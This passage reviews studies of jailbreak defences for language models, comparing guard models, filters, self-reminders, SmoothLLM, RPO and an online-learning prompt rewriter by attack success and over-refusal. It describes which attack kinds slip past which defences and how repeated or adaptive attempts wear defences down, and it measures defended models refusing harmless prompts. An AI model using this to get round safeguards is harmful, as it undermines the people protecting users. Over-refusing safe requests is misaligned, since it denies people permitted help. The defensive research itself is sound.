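On the five open models, the five black-box defences cut ASR by an average of 24 points and the four white-box defences by 8. This does not mean that internal access is of little use.

The output filter checks answers against lists of words and phrases, unlike a trained guard model. It first replaces any answer that contains no refusal phrase with a fixed refusal. It then blocks any remaining answer that contains one of ten words, such as "illegal", "hack" or "virus". Good advice about candle wax contains no refusal phrase, so the user would normally get a refusal. Some harmless answers probably get through only because the list of refusal phrases includes common words such as "is not".

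The input filter applies the same check to the prompt, which makes even less sense because users rarely write refusals. It replaces any prompt that lacks a refusal phrase with "[REDACTED]" and removes the words "bomb" and "kill" from other prompts. Hong and colleagues describe this filter as deliberately conservative and note that both filters can block text containing none of the listed words. The results for these two filters are therefore very weak evidence about black-box filtering in general.

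The perplexity filter is also unusual, because it scores the target's answers rather than the prompt. It returns the most predictable of up to five answers, or a refusal if none is predictable enough. A fluent harmful answer that the target has just written will usually pass, so the 2.7-point reduction can't be used to estimate how well a filter on the prompt would catch optimised strings.

Of the four defences in the white-box group, only GradSafe reads gradients while it runs. The perplexity filter needs token probabilities, RPO adds a fixed piece of text once its search is over, and PrimeGuard's routing should need only text. The group is also so small that excluding PrimeGuard lowers the average cut from 8 points to 0.3.

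The study provides the missing test of GradSafe on disguised requests. GradSafe performed poorly, reducing the attack success rate only from 38.3% to 36.8%, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.2 points for the difference. It left ordinary answers almost unchanged, but mostly because it seldom blocked anything.

### Guard models and safety instructions, alone and combined

Luo and Han asked which defences work well together. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, all usable without the target's weights, and dropped the defences that did the most damage to ordinary answers. They then ran five representative attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. These models are old, but they are easy to jailbreak, which makes a defence's effect easier to see.

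They report ASR cuts as percentages of the undefended rate. If $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ is the success rate of attack $a$ without the defence and $\mathrm{ASR}'_a$ the rate with it, the cut for one target model is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a=1}^{5}\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_a-\mathrm{ASR}'_a}{\mathrm{ASR}_a}.$$

A fall from 50% to 25% therefore counts as a 50% reduction, whereas Hong and colleagues would report a drop of 25 percentage points. The attacker also gets 5 to 80 tries at each harmful goal, depending on the attack, and needs only one to succeed.

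In the table, answer quality is the relative change in the AlpacaEval win rate, measured on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Size is the total number of parameters in the added models, and delay is the change in response time for ordinary questions to Llama-3-8B.

| Defence | ASR cut | Answer quality | Size | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | 2.2% | −16.3% | 0 | – |
| Refusal examples | 12.1% | −1.5% | 0 | – |
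| Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% | 0 | −0.51 s |
| Refusal examples and self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% | 0 | −0.88 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 on prompts | 54.0% | −0.8% | 0.09 billion | – |
| WildGuard on prompts | 79.9% | −9.6% | 7 billion | – |
| Llama Guard 3 on answers | 67.0% | −4.1% | 8 billion | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on answers | 83.7% | −7.4% | 15 billion | +0.13 s |
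| Two guards on prompts, two on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s |
| Two guards on prompts, self-reminder, three guards on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s |

Guard models did far better than safety instructions. Even Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, cut the attack success rate more than any combination of added text. The negative delays probably mean the defended model wrote shorter answers or refused more often.

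Luo and Han recommend the largest set-up in the table when security matters most. At two bytes per parameter, its guards need about 86 gigabytes of memory, while the model they protected in the timing test needs about 16. Two other combinations cut ASR slightly more, by about 98%, but lowered answer quality by over 14%.

Combining guards helps because they miss different attacks. The table shows how often two of the attacks worked on Vicuna. Prompt Guard 2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-safeguard check prompts, while Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard check answers.

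| Guards | Request hidden in a series of prompts | Automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% |
| Two on prompts | 19% | 48% |
| Two on answers | 56% | 11% |
| All four | 20% | 4% |

The guards on answers caught most of the rewritten requests that got past the guards on prompts. They added no protection against the hidden requests, where the rise from 19% to 20% is probably random variation.

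Luo and Han then tested three of these combinations on newer models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. They also counted how many of XSTest's 250 safe prompts each combination blocked. The undefended models refused none of the safe prompts.

| Target | Defence | ASR cut | Answer quality | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Two guards on prompts (7.1 billion) | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
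| | Four guards | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| | Five guards and self-reminder | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two guards on prompts (7.1 billion) | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |
| | Four guards | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| | Five guards and self-reminder | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |

The combinations still protected the newer models well, although Luo and Han had chosen them using much older ones. The two measures of harmless use rank the combinations differently, so a developer would need both to choose between them. The pair of guards on prompts refused only three of 250 safe prompts but lowered answer quality the most, while the larger combinations refused more safe prompts but lowered answer quality less.

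The averages also give attacks that rarely succeed as much weight as those that often do. On undefended GPT-5.4-mini, one attack succeeded on 74% of the 200 goals and another on 52%, but the other three succeeded on 7.5% or less. One of those three worked on only four goals, so blocking those four answers counts as much as blocking all 148 from the most successful attack.

Luo and Han chose all five attacks for their success on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may leave out attacks that would work well against a particular defence.

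### Over-refusal in an agent

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 defences in an agent, a program in which a language model can call tools, look up documents and store notes before it answers. Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools, and either the same model or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final answer. The table shows how often the agent gave harmful help on XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and how often it refused the 250 safe ones. The last column is the average ASR on Llama over nine kinds of jailbreak, each used on 50 AdvBench requests.

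| Defence | Llama, unsafe answered | Llama, safe refused | Qwen, unsafe answered | Qwen, safe refused | Llama, jailbreak ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 8.0% | 3.7% | 2.4% | 34.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 0.0% | 46.8% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 21.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.0% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Self-reminder | 2.0% | 22.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| Goal prioritisation | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.7% | 7.2% | 6.2% |
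| Refusal examples | 2.0% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 20.2% |
| RPO | 6.5% | 57.2% | 4.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 6.5% | 33.2% | 10.4% | 18.8% | 0.7% |

XSTest's unsafe prompts are plain requests, and both models refused nearly all of them without a defence, so a defence could block few more. With erase-and-check, Llama refused about five more unsafe prompts, but it also refused 117 safe prompts instead of 20.

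Safe XSTest prompts are hard for erase-and-check because many of them, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", sound dangerous after a few deletions. On Qwen, the refusal rate hardly changed. If the two models also did the safety checks, one possible reason is that they differed in how readily they flagged a fragment.

SmoothLLM added only two points of over-refusal on Llama, but it made both models answer more unsafe prompts. Hong and colleagues found a similar effect on the open models they tested, where SmoothLLM turned a safe answer to a plain harmful request into a harmful one 11.3% of the time. The typos SmoothLLM adds may hide the words that would have made the model refuse.

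Paraphrasing nearly eliminated jailbreaks, but Llama then refused a third of the safe prompts. The combined score for relevance, quality and helpfulness also fell from 76% to 47%.

An agent can behave unsafely on the way to a safe final answer. In a separate test, Mia and colleagues attacked the agent's planning, which raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, although only 12% of the final answers were harmful. Having the model evaluate itself cut harmful final answers to zero, but 94% of the plans were still unsafe. This matters when a plan leads to an action, such as sending an email, that a filter on the answer can't undo.

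### Where the studies disagree

The studies report very different figures for some of the same defences. To make the figures comparable, this table shows each reduction in attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage of the undefended rate.

| Defence | Hong and colleagues | Luo and Han | Mia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 14% hosted, 19% open | not tested on attacks | 41% |
| RPO | −8% | 2% | 71% |
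| Self-reminder | not tested | 18% | 81% |

Luo and Han did not test SmoothLLM against attacks because it degraded ordinary answers too much. They kept the four prompt-changing defences that degraded answers least, the worst of which lowered quality by 16.3%, so SmoothLLM must have lowered it by more.

The other two studies disagree about SmoothLLM largely because they used different attacks. SmoothLLM works best against optimised strings that stop working after a few changes, which explains its success in Robey and colleagues' original tests. But strings found with gradients succeeded only 8% of the time on Hong and colleagues' undefended open models and never on Mia and colleagues' undefended Llama, so there were few successful attacks of the kind SmoothLLM was designed to stop.

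In Mia and colleagues' tests, most of SmoothLLM's benefit was against three other attacks. It cut the success rate of requests written in a cipher from 40% to 6%, of nested stories from 42% to 6%, and of evolved hand-written prompts from 76% to 48%. It barely reduced the success rate of requests hidden in computer code, from 62% to 60%. SmoothLLM's overall measured benefit therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind a study includes.

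The studies probably tested different versions of RPO. Luo and Han used the string its developers published, while Hong and colleagues ran a search with their own settings. In Mia and colleagues' agent, RPO raised the time per answer from 14 to 150 seconds and the token count from about 300 to 3,000, which a fixed string of 20 tokens couldn't do by itself.

Part of the gap for self-reminders comes from how tries are counted. Luo and Han also report how often each attack worked in a single run, with every version of it tried once, and by those figures the average reduction would be about 29% instead of 18%. Differences between the target models probably explain much of the rest. Xie and colleagues found that reminders help only models that have already learned what to refuse, and Llama-3.1-8B has had far better safety training than Vicuna.

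Guard models' results varied even more with the set-up. Prompt Guard blocked every safe XSTest prompt in Mia and colleagues' agent, but Luo and Han's pairing of Prompt Guard 2 with WildGuard blocked only three of the same 250 prompts. Llama Guard, which did badly in the AlcaTRAz study, lowered answer quality by only 4.1% here. If a guard model blocks nearly everything in a test, the developer should check the configuration before rejecting the model.

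An average can also make a specialised defence look mediocre. Luo and Han's perplexity filter, which did score prompts, cut ASR by an average of 19.2% across five attacks. It stopped almost all of one kind of optimised string, reducing that attack's success on Vicuna from 93% to 1%, but had essentially no effect on the other four. A defence that completely stopped one of the five attacks and had no effect on the rest would average 20%.

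### Many attempts at the same goal

Attackers can usually try again. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Replayed attack prompts got past Anthropic's first pair of classifiers about 0.5% of the time. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%.

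| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 39% |

If each attempt has only a small chance of success, a defence that cuts that chance by a factor of ten means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to get the same result. This helps a lot against a person who writes each prompt by hand, but much less against a program that sends them automatically.

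The formula fits randomised defences particularly well. If each of ten copies has a 20% chance of jailbreaking the model, SmoothLLM's vote fails about 0.6% of the time. Because SmoothLLM makes new random changes on every call, an attacker who sends the same prompt 200 times has about a 72% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. AlcaTRAz makes the same changes every time, so resending a prompt helps only if the target model's own answers vary.

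In practice, attempts often aren't independent, because some goals are much easier than others. The table uses Luo and Han's data to check this, comparing the share of goals on which at least one attempt worked with the share the formula predicts if every goal had the same chance of success.

| Target and attack | Success per try | Tries | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, plain request | 32.4% | 15 | 99.7% | 83% |
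| Claude Sonnet 4, template with a searched string | 11.9% | 15 | 85% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 4.6% | 80 | 98% | 11% |

GPT-4o repeatedly answered a few of the plain requests and almost never answered the rest. Some of those it answered may have been acceptable under its rules. When the chance of success varies between goals, the formula always overstates how many will eventually be achieved, so 63% is a reasonable warning but not a reliable forecast.

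Retries can cancel out a defence that looks useful on a single try. Refusal examples with a self-reminder cut one attack's per-try success rate on Vicuna from 83% to 51%. Within 15 tries, the attacker succeeded on all 100 goals, with or without the defence.

A provider can make repeated jailbreak attempts harder by monitoring accounts as well as prompts. Luo and Han note that some providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that keep breaking the rules.

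An attacker who learns from each refusal is a more serious problem, because the chance of success can rise with every attempt. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that attackers who adapted to a defence could get past most of the published defences they tested.

### A defence that learns between prompts

Almost all the defences described so far stay the same while an attacker experiments with them. Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, propose one that changes. A small language model, with 410 million parameters or fewer, rewrites every prompt before it reaches the target and keeps learning while the service runs (online learning). The target's weights don't change, so the defence is black-box.

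The developers train the rewriter in two stages before the service starts. It first learns to turn jailbreaks back into the plain harmful requests behind them. It then learns by trial and error, earning a reward when the target refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one well. Kaneko and colleagues expected these two aims to be compatible, because a jailbreak tends to be long and convoluted, while a short, clear prompt is easier both to answer and to refuse.

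Once the service is running, learning works as follows:

1. The rewriter changes the prompt, and the target answers the new version.
2. If the answer contains one of 208 refusal phrases, the program treats the prompt as harmful.
3. After every five prompts, it updates the rewriter to make refusals of such prompts more reliable.
4. It also retrains the rewriter on some of the original harmful and harmless examples, so that the rewriter doesn't forget them.

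An automated attack sends many nearly identical prompts, which could push every update in the same direction and leave the rewriter useless for anything else. The program therefore keeps a running average of past gradients and splits each new gradient $g_t$ into a part along that average, $g_t^{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $g_t^{\perp}$. It then updates the rewriter with

$$g_t' = 0.01\,g_t^{\parallel} + g_t^{\perp}.$$

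This step removes nearly all of what repeats earlier updates and keeps what is new. Removing the step raised ASR on Llama 3 by about 11 points, more than removing any other part of the method did.

The table shows how often one kind of automated rewriting succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard, when it searched against the defended model. The rewriter's training data excluded the attack under test.

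| Target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Back-translation | Rewriter, no updates | Rewriter, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 60% | 56% | 43% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 88% | 75% | 63% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama-3-70B | 98% | 73% | 66% | 61% | 31% |

The updates cut the remaining success rate by 30% to 49%, depending on the target, but nearly a third of the attacks still worked. Retrying helps an attacker much less when the success rate keeps falling. In an invented example, each attempt starts with a 0.5% chance of success, and that chance drops by a tenth after every five attempts. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is then about 22%, compared with 63% if the rate stayed at 0.5%, and further attempts add almost nothing. However, a clever attacker might find new prompts faster than the rewriter learns.

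Ordinary answers seemed to improve slightly. Kaneko and colleagues measured the target model's perplexity on good reference answers, where lower is better. It fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o-mini and from 7.4 to 7.0 on Llama 3. With SmoothLLM, it rose to 9.2 and 10.2, respectively. But perplexity doesn't measure how many harmless questions the target refused.

Over-refusal should be tested separately because the program learns from the target's refusals without checking whether they were right. If the target wrongly refuses a question about killing a Python process, the next update will encourage refusals of similar questions. Retraining on the original harmless examples and adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting weights should each limit this. If all users share one rewriter, an attacker's prompts could also affect the answers other people get.

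The updates need extra computation, including more calls to the target to score new rewrites. Kaneko and colleagues warn that this could be a problem for services that must respond in real time.
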